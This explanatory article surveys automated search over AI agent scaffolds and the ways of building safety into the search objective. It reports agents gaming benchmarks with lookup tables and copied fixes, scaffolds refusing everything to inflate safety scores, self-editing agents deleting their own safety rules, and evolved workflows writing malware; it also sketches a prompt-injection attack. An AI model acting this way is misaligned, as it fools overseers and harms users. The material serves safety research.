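# Safety Criteria in Automated Agent Design Search

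## What is automated agent design search, and what does it score?

Automated agent design search is a way to build AI agents in which a language model writes the designs and a benchmark ranks them. The model writes a candidate agent, a program runs it on a set of test tasks and records a score, and the model then writes more candidates with the earlier designs and their scores in its prompt. After tens of rounds, the researchers keep the highest-scoring agent. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named the research area in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, usually shortened to ADAS, and supplied one of its first general algorithms. Most searches score how well a candidate does a job, such as answering exam questions or fixing bugs. Some newer ones also score safety.

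### The scaffold

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into the model and a scaffold around it, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many engineers call the scaffold a harness.

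A small scaffold might call a model three times. The first call sends a question with an instruction to reason step by step and answer. The second sends the question and the answer with an instruction to look for mistakes. The third sends the question, the answer and the criticism, and asks for a final decision. The same model can answer, criticize and decide, since only the text it receives differs, and the whole scaffold fits in a few dozen lines of Python. One of the scaffolds that Hu and colleagues obtained from their search is a larger version of this. Four "experts" (in physics, chemistry, biology and general science) each answer, critics from the other fields review each answer, the experts revise, and a final call decides.

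Changing the scaffold changes behaviour because a language model's output depends on its input. A scaffold search doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. But the scaffold determines what text reaches the model, which of its outputs turn into actions, and when the agent stops. Without the critic in the example, an arithmetic error goes straight to the user. If the critic is told to reject any answer about explosives, the agent starts turning chemistry students away, even though the model's weights are the same.

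*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in benchmark performance from changing only the harness around a fixed model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) tested one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 40 bug-fixing tasks from two open-source Python projects. The model solved 2 tasks with a simple hand-written harness and 16 with one that an automated search had improved. The sample is small, but a gap that size is hard to attribute to chance. The improved harness shortened old tool outputs to keep them from crowding the model's input, and it normally blocked the agent from finishing until it had changed some code and run a test successfully. A version that put a rule against empty or untested fixes in the prompt, with no code to enforce it, solved 1 task.

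Scaffold search is also much cheaper than training. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a commercial model can run a search, without the specialised hardware that training requires. Ren and colleagues add that scaffold changes are typically faster to make and easier to reverse than weight changes.

### One cycle of the search

Hu and colleagues divide any such method into three parts. The *search space* is the set of agents that the method can express. For example, a method that can only rewrite prompts can't add a critic to a starting design that lacks one. Their own search space is Python code, which can in principle express any scaffold. The *search algorithm* determines which designs to try next. The *evaluation function* scores each candidate.

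Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, starts from seed scaffolds, which are hand-written designs from earlier research. The reading, mathematics and science experiments used seven. One, chain-of-thought, asks the model to reason before it answers. Another has several copies of the model debate. The program scores each seed and stores its code and score in an archive.

Next, the meta-agent, a language model (GPT-4 in these experiments), writes a new candidate. Its prompt contains a description of the task, basic helper code, the archive so far and an instruction to maximise the performance score by proposing "interestingly new" agents. It returns its reasoning, a name for the design and a Python function, then reviews the proposal twice for bugs and for too close a resemblance to earlier designs. The program then runs the function on a set of validation questions, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 as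 the model inside the scaffold. If the code crashes, the meta-agent receives the error message and has up to five attempts to fix the code. The finished candidate joins the archive with its score, whether good or bad, and the next round begins. A run on one of these subjects lasted 30 rounds.

Methods differ most in how they choose parents, the earlier designs on which a new one builds. In the pseudocode of *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), a function selects the part of the archive that the meta-agent will read before each proposal. Meta Agent Search gives the meta-agent the whole archive. Lee and colleagues store the code, scores and full execution logs of every earlier candidate in a folder, and a coding agent searches it for whatever it judges useful, with no selection rule. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) scores safety as well as task success and draws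 parents from the candidates with the best trade-offs between the two.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) arranges the candidates as a tree in which every node is a complete workflow, the paper's term for a scaffold with a fixed sequence of model calls. In each round the program picks a node, usually a high-scoring one, though every contender and the blank starting template have some chance of being picked. A language model makes one modification to it, and the program runs the result five times on validation tasks. The program then records at the parent node whether the modification helped, so that later attempts from that node can reuse what worked and avoid what failed.

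On a reading test, the agent that Hu and colleagues found scored 79.4 out of 100, against 64.2 for chain-of-thought and 65.8 for the best hand-written design. In mathematics it scored 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best hand-written design. On general-knowledge and graduate science questions it led by only 3 to 4 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gains do not carry over to every setting. Zhang and colleagues ran ADAS for 30 rounds to compare it with their own method, AFlow, using a newer model inside the scaffolds. ADAS averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks, below the 72.8 that the model scored with a single plain query. AFlow averaged 80.3, and the best hand-written method 76.0. A search can therefore return an agent that does worse than the model with no scaffold, and the result depends on the algorithm, the model and the number of rounds.

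### What the score leaves out

The meta-agent's prompt influences which designs appear, but the score determines how they rank. Any property the score leaves out can get better or worse without affecting which candidate wins.

Token use is a harmless example. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write. Shah and Kathrotia compared two procedures. The first rewrote the whole scaffold with no limit on token use. The second accepted a change only if it passed validation and kept the agent under 110,000 tokens per task. The resulting agents solved 17 and 16 of 40 held-out tasks, but the first agent used about 452,000 tokens per task and the second about 47,000.

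Safety, like cost, can suffer when the score leaves it out. Hu and colleagues list safety, performance, cost and speed as objectives that an evaluation function might include, but their experiments optimise only performance. Suppose that a seed scaffold tells the model to decline dangerous requests, and that a candidate replaces this instruction with a better hint about fractions. The candidate's score on a mathematics benchmark would not fall and might rise. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) identifies this risk in its own method, since an agent that edits its harness may remove the safety restrictions written there. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in some agents that revised their own models, memory, tools or workflows, even though nobody intended to weaken it.

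### How researchers measure safety

To put safety into the score, researchers need a number for it, and the number comes from one of several quite different tests.

Harmful-request benchmarks, the simplest kind, consist of prompts that ask for something an agent should not provide, often worded to get around the model's training. The safety score is the share of prompts that the agent handles safely. Free-form replies have no answer key, so a second language model, the LLM judge, usually grades them. In AgentBreeder, for instance, each candidate answered 100 such prompts, and a judge assessed the replies with yes/no questions based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. This kind of test is easy to run on hundreds of candidates, but the judge's grades can be wrong, and the search may favor scaffolds that get high grades without being safer.

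In a prompt-injection test, the attack comes from someone other than the user. For example, the user asks the agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains an attacker's instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, so a lower rate means a safer agent. Because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, testers can also record whether the agent finished the user's task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a search for harnesses that resist injection, builds new candidates only from designs that still complete enough of their tasks.

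A third option, for agents that write software, is to attack the software. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) runs two kinds of check on the code that an agent produces. Unit tests measure whether the code works by comparing its behaviour with what it should do, and proof-of-concept exploits measure whether it is secure by attacking a particular weakness. The agent never sees the exploit while it writes the code. The scores come from running code, so they don't depend on a judge that the agent could persuade. However, the scope is narrow, because a failed exploit shows only that one attack failed and gives no information about how the agent would answer a request for help with a poison.

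### Gaming and held-out tests

Each of these numbers, like a task score, stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to. Shah and Kathrotia collect cases from coding benchmarks in which agents looked up the human programmer's fix in the project's version history, and others in which a search produced programs that were just lookup tables of the expected test outputs. Similarly, Rosser and Foerster found scaffolds that raised their safety score by refusing any question outside their domain.

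Gaming the score is more likely in a search than with a single hand-built agent. An engineer who writes one agent might never find a shortcut, but a search tries dozens of designs, and if just one contains a shortcut, that design will rise to the top of the ranking and the search will copy it into later candidates.

Luck has a similar effect. With 128 validation questions and accuracy near one half, chance alone typically moves a score by about four percentage points, so the winner among thirty candidates probably owes some of its lead to chance. The standard remedy for both problems is a held-out test, a set of tasks or attacks that researchers keep out of the search and use only to check its result. Hu and colleagues searched with 128 reading questions and reported results on 800 others. Zhang and colleagues searched on a fifth of their data and tested on the rest. Shah and Kathrotia recommend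 dividing tasks into three sets, one for finding improvements, one for accepting or rejecting them, and one for the final report. In their own experiment, which used very small sets, one proposed change raised accuracy on the 12 tasks used to find it but lowered accuracy on the 8 validation tasks.

A held-out test exposes designs that memorised answers or scored well by chance, because their scores drop on new questions. It is much less effective at detecting a shortcut that works equally well on new material. For example, a scaffold that declines every request will also decline the held-out harmful ones, so its safety score will not drop. Detecting this requires a different measurement, such as whether the agent still helps with harmless requests.

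These difficulties matter for the proposal to include safety in the score. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edits its own scaffold and was tested on benchmarks that mainly measured capability. The paper suggests adding safety evaluations to those benchmarks, to vet each new version before it becomes the meta-agent for the next round. Several research groups have since built searches that score safety alongside task success. This raises the question of whether such searches find safer agents or only agents with higher safety scores.

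## What happens to safety when the search scores only task success?

A search that scores only task success can make agents much less safe, but it does not always do so. In one experiment published in 2025, a search for better coding agents removed most of the agent's refusals to write malware. In another published that year, most of the scaffolds found by searches on question-answering benchmarks scored higher on a safety test than comparable hand-written designs.

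### A coding search that removed refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* ran AFlow, the tree-shaped workflow search, for 20 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the model inside the scaffold. The search used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that each ask for a function's code given its name, inputs and description. It started from a single step that asks the model for an answer, and accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

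The researchers then tested the starting workflow and the best evolved one on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious programs such as viruses, ransomware and botnets. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 0 for a clear refusal to 10 for fully working malware. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% (58 requests) to 5.6% (9 requests), and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Sampling error is below eight percentage points for each rate, which is too small to explain the drop in refusals between these two workflows.

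The evolved workflow asks the model for three independent solutions, and an "ensemble" step picks the one it judges most consistent. Nothing in this workflow looks dangerous, but according to the paper, the ensemble step tends to favour the more detailed solution, and when the request is malicious, the extra detail often makes the output more harmful. In the paper's example, the request is for a botnet program that takes commands from a control server and sends spam. Two drafts only print a message about contacting the server. The other opens a real connection and reads commands from it, and the ensemble step chooses that draft because it follows the description most fully.

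The example shows how the output becomes more harmful, but it can't explain the missing refusals, because all three drafts complied. A rough calculation suggests one cause. If each draft refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble step always chose code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three drafts did, which is 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. The observed rate was 5.6%. The drafts aren't really independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, and this would raise the predicted rate above 4.8%.

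The attempted repair also suggests that the ensemble step was only part of the problem. When the researchers added an instruction to that step to avoid unsafe solutions, the refusal rate recovered only to 13.1%. If the drafts had still contained refusals as often as the original workflow's outputs, a step that reliably followed this instruction should have brought the rate back to at least 36%. Either the step often failed to follow the instruction, or the drafts contained fewer refusals than before.

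### Question-answering searches with mixed results

Rosser and Foerster ran AgentBreeder with its safety score switched off, as a comparison for their main experiments. They ran the search once on each of three benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each run lasted 20 generations, with ten new scaffolds per generation. They also tested the best scaffolds from the original ADAS search, which had no safety objective either. All the scaffolds ran on GPT-4o mini. The safety test used SaladData, a set of harmful questions reworded with jailbreak techniques, and a judge graded the answers.

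The paper lists three seed scaffolds without naming them. Each has the highest task score of the three on a different benchmark, so each is probably the best seed for that benchmark. The table below pairs scaffolds with benchmarks on that assumption. Each cell gives the task score, then the safety score, from 500 held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Seed scaffold | ADAS scaffold | AgentBreeder, task score only |
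|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 70.4 / 31.2 | 72.0 / 57.0 | 72.3 / 39.4 |
| MMLU | 82.6 / 17.8 | 80.4 / 76.4 | 82.4 / 58.0 |
| GPQA | 39.4 / 55.6 | 37.4 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 43.8 |

On this pairing, safety rose in five cases and fell in one. The ADAS scaffold for MMLU reached 76.4, only eight points below the 84.4 that AgentBreeder later reached on the same benchmark when optimising for safety. Rosser and Foerster describe a modest gain from their own task-only runs and conclude that ignoring safety creates no strong push either way. That is fair about the direction of the changes but understates their size. Scaffolds that are equally good at answering questions can evidently differ greatly in safety. The safety scores of their three scaffolds differ from those of the paired seeds by +8, +40 and −12 points, while the task scores differ by less than two points each, well inside the margins of error.

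Some of that movement may be measurement noise. The paper also reports a test of the seven seeds on the same safety questions with the scoring reversed, so that unsafe answers earned points. Converting those scores back to the original scale should roughly reproduce the original results, and for six seeds the two figures differ by at most eight points. For the seventh, a scaffold that assigns expert roles to the model, the figures are 18.0 and 53.6. The paper does not explain this gap of about 36 points, which is nearly as large as the 40-point difference between AgentBreeder's MMLU scaffold and its paired seed.

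### Possible reasons for the difference

One plausible reason is that the malware test closely resembles the coding task. RedCode-Gen requests, like HumanEval problems, describe a function to implement. A step that picks the draft most faithful to the description will therefore raise both accuracy on HumanEval and harm on RedCode-Gen. Jailbreak prompts don't resemble multiple-choice science questions, so a scaffold tuned to return a single letter may give useless responses to them. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. Running the coding workflow on SaladData and the question-answering scaffolds on RedCode-Gen would do so.

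The two benchmarks also score useless replies differently. On RedCode-Gen, irrelevant code scores 1, so it does not count as a refusal. SaladData's judge looks for violations of a set of principles, and an empty or off-topic reply may contain none. Rosser and Foerster measured helpfulness in their safety-seeking runs to catch such replies, but their table for the task-only runs has no helpfulness column. The 76.4 could therefore come from an agent that recognises harmful requests or from one that handles unfamiliar requests badly.

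Measured losses in unscored requirements can depend heavily on how violations are counted. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested three programs that rewrite a prompt to raise a single score. The starting prompts for the question-answering tasks also asked the model to cite its sources, keep answers short and decline when the text did not contain the answer, but none of this affected the score. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points and valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points. Most of the citation loss came from replies that were cut off. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, so many replies hit the 200-token limit before giving an answer, and the scoring rule counted each of these as a violation of every content requirement. When Han and Kim raised the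 limit to 1,024 tokens, the losses in citation, abstention and length almost disappeared. On another dataset, SQuAD 2.0, the optimised prompts made the model slightly better at declining unanswerable questions.

Hand-written scaffolds can cause similar errors. In a pilot experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, through a scaffold that splits each problem into parts. The splitting removed the multiple-choice options. A DeepSeek model answered 33.3% of 57 questions correctly with a short context and 69.7% of 66 questions with a long one. On a benchmark, the lower score would make the agent look less truthful, even though the cause was the missing options.

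The choice of model could also matter, but no experiment has run both searches on the same model. Liu and Long (2026) provide indirect evidence that it matters in *Masked Erosion*. They gave an agent four written rules against using other people's passwords. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two rules alone was enough to keep misuse at or below 5%. With the weaker Qwen3-30B, no single rule was enough. A scaffold change that is harmless with one model may therefore be harmful with another.

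Finally, the evidence covers very few runs. The AFlow result comes from one search, and the SaladData results come from six scaffolds, one for each combination of method and benchmark. If safety varies widely between repeated runs of the same search, these seven outcomes are compatible with almost any average effect.

### Agents that learn from task feedback

More recent measurements come mainly from agents that revise their own harness as they work, a process closely related to design search. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated personal assistant's workspace with a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The agents could edit their instructions, memory procedures or tools. They received feedback on whether they had completed each task, but not on whether they had acted safely. The researchers then froze each agent and compared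 it with a copy that had never edited itself.

The evolved agents failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unedited copies in 833 (24%). One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. The eight-point gap probably overstates the average effect, because the researchers used an automated procedure that rewrote the test tasks to find cases where the evolved agent failed and its copy did not. Even so, only the unedited copy failed on 242 task versions, compared with 514 where only the evolved agent failed. The paper also reports 316 failures by evolved agents in 720 tests, against none for the copies. Those tests were cases the procedure had selected, so the result shows that such failures exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

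Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the workflow. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which a retrieved memory of past work turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the memory was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, as with instructions for lighting something inside a home. In others, the agent had looked safe because a formatting error stopped it from completing the harmful task, and the memory fixed that error.

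Yu and colleagues also ran a coding search that accepted changes based only on functional tests, but the model proposing the changes could read the grader's raw error output, which may have included safety information.

### Chance and selection

The two 2025 experiments lack the repeated trials that So and colleagues ran. In their set-up, a program edits a harness and an acceptance rule compares the new version with the old one on a batch of tasks, usually 40. The simplest rule keeps any version that solves more tasks. In the password experiment, the harness began with the four rules described above, and in each of eight rounds the program proposed deleting one of them. Because the rules overlapped, the first deletions usually caused no visible harm. They also had almost no effect on task success, so luck decided whether most of them were accepted.

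Five of the six harnesses lost their protection under this rule, and four of those had no safeguards left at the end. On held-out tasks that contained another user's password, the final agents misused it 32% of the time on average. They did no better on ordinary held-out tasks, solving 35.8% compared with 40.0% for the original harness. A stricter rule, which required a statistically significant improvement, kept all six harnesses protected.

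The paper borrows two terms from population genetics for what can happen to a safeguard. Under drift, removing it barely affects the task score, and chance decides whether it survives. Under selection, removing it really does raise the task score, and the search removes it for that reason. The difference depends on

z = g√n / σ

where g is the true gain in task success from an edit, n is the number of tasks in the batch, and σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task difference between the two versions. The simple rule accepts the edit with a probability of about Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The significance test accepts it with a probability of about Φ(z − 1.645) at the usual 5% level. For an edit with no effect, z is 0, and the two probabilities are about 50% and 5%. For an edit with a z of 3, they are above 99% and about 91%. The significance test blocks lucky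 deletions but lets most of the profitable ones through.

So and colleagues demonstrated selection in a simulated operations service, where the agent clears out old cache entries and must not delete one that is still in use. When the agent had only three steps per task, its safeguards used up steps that it needed for the work. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. With three steps, the significance test failed to protect 7 of 12 harnesses, and the simple rule failed to protect 11. With four steps, the safeguards no longer took steps the agent needed, and the failures dropped to 2 for the significance test and 5 for the simple rule.

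In most of these experiments, every proposal was a deletion, so they show what an acceptance rule lets through but not how often a meta-agent would suggest deleting a safeguard. Safety could also only go down in those experiments, whereas in an open-ended search the meta-agent may just as easily add a critic or a final check that happens to make the agent more cautious. When So and colleagues asked a language model to make the harness cheaper and let it rewrite the code freely, it rarely deleted a rule outright but often loosened the checks inside one. They proposed the drift explanation only after a selection effect they had predicted for the password experiment failed to replicate, so the explanation needs testing in other settings.

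Still, the distinction between drift and selection fits the two 2025 results well. AgentBreeder's task-only scaffolds were barely better at their tasks than the seeds, but their safety scores changed by up to 40 points, with some rising and others falling, as expected from drift. The AFlow workflow gained almost 12 points on coding, and the step that picks the most complete program probably contributed to both that gain and the extra harm, as expected from selection. An unscored safety property can therefore improve or worsen. It drifts when the scaffold changes that affect it don't affect the task score, and it declines when unsafe behaviour helps with the task. It could also improve if a habit that helps with the task, such as checking an answer before acting, also makes the agent safer.

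Reading the final scaffold may not reveal the loss of safety. Using task success as the only score, So and colleagues also ran GEPA, one of the prompt optimisers that Han and Kim tested, three times. GEPA kept every safety rule word for word, but a weaker model misused passwords when running two of the three final scaffolds.

Measuring task success more precisely does not solve the problem either. In the cache experiment, So and colleagues made one safeguard reduce task success by 15 points and applied the significance test. With batches of 20 tasks, all six harnesses stayed protected. With batches of 40, all six lost their protection, because the larger sample was enough to show that deleting the safeguard improved the score.

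## How can safety be written into the objective?

Adding a safety score to the objective lets the search keep a safeguard that lowers task success. But each candidate then has two scores, and the program needs a rule for comparing a candidate that is better at the task with one that is safer.

Four invented candidates show how the rules differ. T(x) and S(x) are the task and safety scores of candidate x. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

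| Candidate | Task score T | Safety score S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 |

### Pareto dominance and the front

Some comparisons need no opinion about how much safety is worth. Candidate x dominates candidate y if

T(x) ≥ T(y) and S(x) ≥ S(y), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

B dominates D because it is better on both scores. Among A, B and C, each gain on one score comes with a loss on the other, so none dominates another. These three form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

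Evolutionary algorithms that search for such fronts date from the 1990s, according to *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024), a set of university lecture notes. NSGA-II, a well-known example, sorts the population into layers. The top layer is the front, the next is the front of the remaining candidates, and so on. Here A, B and C are in the top layer and D is below them. Within a layer, NSGA-II ranks candidates higher if few others have similar scores, which keeps the population varied.

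Another algorithm, MAP-Elites, maintains variety among the designs by dividing candidates into niches by type and breeding from the best in each niche. Rosser and Foerster combined the two ideas in AgentBreeder by grouping similar scaffolds and computing a separate Pareto front for each group. D could still become a parent there if it were the only member of its group.

The Pareto front doesn't determine which of A, B and C to choose, and it can contain useless agents. An agent that refuses every request, with scores (0, 1.00), would be on the front because no other candidate has as high a safety score. Adding objectives also enlarges the front. If D were the cheapest agent to run, adding cost as a third objective would put D on the front. With enough objectives, nearly every candidate is on the front, and the search has little basis for choosing parents.

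### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a whole front in one number. It measures the region of score space that the front dominates, down to a reference point that the researcher chooses. With two scores the region is an area. Measured from the origin, it splits into three rectangles, one each for C, B and A:

0.55 × 0.90 + (0.68 − 0.55) × 0.60 + (0.80 − 0.68) × 0.40 = 0.495 + 0.078 + 0.048 = 0.621

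D adds nothing to the hypervolume because its rectangle lies inside B's. The hypervolume rises whenever a new candidate pushes the front outwards, so researchers can use it to track a search. Some algorithms also use it to select candidates. SMS-EMOA, which Emmerich and Deutz describe, adds one candidate at a time and then drops the one whose removal leaves the largest hypervolume.

Hypervolume describes the whole set and says little about any one agent in it. A single agent that scored 0.79 on both measures would have a hypervolume of 0.624, slightly more than A, B and C together. How much each agent contributes also depends on the reference point. With the origin as the reference point, removing C would lower the hypervolume by 0.165 and removing B would lower it by only 0.026. With (0.50, 0.30) as the reference point, removing C would lower it by 0.015, while removing B would still lower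 it by 0.026, the largest drop of the three.

### Weighted sums

To get a single ranking, a program can turn the two scores into one, a step called scalarisation. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

U(x) = w·T(x) + (1 − w)·S(x)

Here w is the weight on the task, between 0 and 1. With equal weights (w = 0.5), A scores 0.600, B 0.640, C 0.725 and D 0.575, so C wins. The weights determine how much added safety makes up for lost task success. At equal weights, a design that loses a point of task success scores higher overall if it gains more than a point of safety. With w = 0.7, A wins because its task success outweighs its poor safety, even though it handles only 40% of harmful requests safely.

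*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) optimized single prompts for both accuracy and security before AgentBreeder applied two scores to whole scaffolds. It alternated between rewrites meant to improve accuracy and rewrites meant to improve security, which was measured with harmful requests. Sinha, Cui and colleagues considered Pareto methods too resource-intensive. By default, they weighted the two objectives equally and returned the five best prompts for a user to choose from.

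On one of their tasks, orthography analysis, the top prompt scored 0.610 for accuracy and 0.933 for security, and the fourth scored 0.690 and 0.800. The weighted sums, 0.772 and 0.745, are close, but the trade-offs are quite different. Putting all the weight on accuracy gave 0.710 and 0.440. (The text of the paper assigns that row to security alone, but the scores only make sense the other way round.)

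With positive weights, the winner of a weighted sum is always on the Pareto front. The reverse does not hold, because some candidates on the front can't win under any weights. B is one of them. At B's task score of 0.68, the straight line from A to C has a safety score of

0.40 + (0.80 − 0.68) × (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.64

B's safety score is 0.60, so B lies below the line. It beats A only when w is below 0.625 and C only when w is above 0.698, so no weight makes B the winner. The winner changes from C to A as w rises past 2/3. Mathematicians call a front with such a dent non-convex.

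An operator who can mix agents can match B's average safety and beat its average task score without finding B. Sending a random 60% of requests to A and the rest to C gives average scores of 0.70 and 0.60. However, most requests would then go to A, the least safe agent, and an attacker who can try again will soon reach it.

Whether real Pareto fronts have dents is an empirical question. Yu and colleagues criticise weighted sums for missing candidates in these dents, but on their own secure-coding benchmarks, better harnesses often improved functionality and security together. They think the main benefit of their chosen method is that it keeps the search focused on whichever score lags furthest behind.

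### Distance from the ideal point

Their alternative is the weighted Tchebycheff distance. It starts from an ideal point made up of the best value seen on each score, here T* = 0.80 (from A) and S* = 0.90 (from C). Each candidate's value is its largest weighted shortfall from that point:

g(x) = max{ w·(T* − T(x)), (1 − w)·(S* − S(x)) }

The lowest value wins. With a weight of 0.7 on the task and 0.3 on safety, the arithmetic is as follows.

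| Candidate | Weighted task shortfall | Weighted safety shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 0.00 = 0.000 | 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 | 0.3 × 0.00 = 0.000 | 0.175 |
| D | 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.140 | 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 | 0.140 |

B wins because only each design's worse shortfall counts, so A's perfect task result can't make up for its poor safety. A weighted sum with the same weights selects A. Emmerich and Deutz explain that for any point on the front, some choice of weights will reach it, even where the front curves inward.

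The rule can rank a candidate equal to a slightly worse one. An agent with scores (0.675, 0.60) would tie with B at 0.090, although B is better at the task and equally safe. The usual remedy is to add a very small multiple of the summed shortfalls. Evenly spaced weights also may not produce evenly spread solutions, as *The MOEADr Package* (2018) points out. In the example, task weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 select C, C, C, B and A.

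The ideal point can also shift when the search produces a useless candidate. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B has a value of 0.12 and C has 0.15, so B wins because lower is better. If the search then produces the agent that refuses everything, the best safety score seen rises to 1.00 and B's value rises to 0.16. C now wins, although neither B nor C has changed.

In 2007, Qingfu Zhang and Hui Li developed MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm based on such distances, as *Solving Portfolio Optimization Problems Using MOEA/D and Levy Flight* (2020) recounts. It splits a problem with several objectives into many single-score problems, each with its own weights, and solves them at the same time. Yu and colleagues apply it to harnesses. Each set of weights has a current best harness, which a language model edits to make a new one. The new harness can replace the current best for the same or similar weights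 if its distance under those weights is smaller. It can replace at most two, which stops one design from quickly taking over the population.

Yu and colleagues choose the harness with the highest min(T, S) for their final test. The four candidates have minimums of 0.40, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55, so the rule selects B. This is equivalent to minimizing the Tchebycheff distance to an ideal point of (1, 1) with equal weights. With the observed ideal point of (0.80, 0.90), equal weights would select C.

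Two separate scores don't reveal how often an agent succeeds at both things at once. When both come from the same tasks, as in secure coding, researchers can also measure J, the share of attempts that are both functional and secure. The separate scores only limit its range:

max(0, T + S − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(T, S)

The range is 0.28 to 0.60 for B and 0.45 to 0.55 for C. C could therefore deliver working, secure code more often than B, even though the lower of B's two scores is higher than the lower of C's. J has no meaning when the two scores come from different questions, as in AgentBreeder.

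### Thresholds and floors

A safety threshold turns safety into an entry requirement:

maximise T(x) subject to S(x) ≥ s

With s = 0.55, A drops out, and B wins because it has the highest task score of the remaining three. Task success can't make up for missing the threshold, and exceeding it earns no extra credit.

A utility floor reverses the roles. With risk defined as R(x) = 1 − S(x), the rule is

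minimise R(x) subject to T(x) ≥ t

A floor of t = 0.60 excludes C. Of the remaining agents, B has the lowest risk, at 0.40, compared with 0.45 for D and 0.60 for A, so B is selected again. The floor also excludes the agent that refuses everything. *Evolution Under Fire*, the search for injection-resistant harnesses, applies a floor when it chooses parents.

Both rules select B here, but they favor different later candidates. An agent scoring (0.69, 0.55) would replace B under the threshold, and one scoring (0.60, 0.61) would replace it under the floor. Over many rounds, safety can fall to the required minimum under a threshold, and task success can fall to its minimum under a floor.

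Constraints of this kind have a longer history in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, meaning the robot's way of choosing actions, J is its expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. They argued that for systems working around people, a limit is a more natural way to express safety than a penalty inside the reward. Their method keeps each change to the policy small and guarantees that the cost stays near the limit. The proven margin is √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where δ limits the size of the change, γ discounts future costs, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of a single action can alter the expected cost. With δ = 0.01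 and γ = 0.99, the margin is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee can be very loose.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, carried the idea over to language models. They trained one model to predict how helpful people would find a reply and another to predict how harmful. Ideally, every reply would stay below the harm limit. Because that is hard to guarantee, they limited average harm instead, which allows some harmful replies if enough others are harmless. They then solved

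min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_R(θ) + λ·J_C(θ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, J_R is average helpfulness, and J_C is average harm measured against the limit. The multiplier λ is a weight on harm that adjusts itself, rising while harm exceeds the limit and falling when harm is below it.

Choosing among fixed candidates this way would bring back the problem with weighted sums, because the ranking still depends on T + λS and no value of λ selects B. With a threshold of 0.55, λ would rise while A led and fall while C led, so the winner would alternate between them. Checking each candidate directly against the threshold avoids this.

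Measurement error affects any threshold. Suppose the program tests each candidate on 100 harmful requests and requires 55 safe responses. A candidate whose true rate is 50% will pass about 18% of the time, and at least one of ten such candidates will pass about 87% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a related objection, that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of harm rather than only the average.

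A scaffold search could use the high-probability version by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above the threshold. At 95% confidence, a candidate would need about 63 safe responses out of 100. B, with 60, would fail, so the search would select C. With 400 requests, B would pass at the same rate of 0.60.

### Lexicographic order

Lexicographic order ranks the objectives by priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the next. With safety first, x ranks above y if

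S(x) > S(y), or S(x) = S(y) and T(x) > T(y).

This selects C, while putting the task first selects A. Exact ties are rare when each score averages many tests, so the lower-priority objective hardly ever affects the result.

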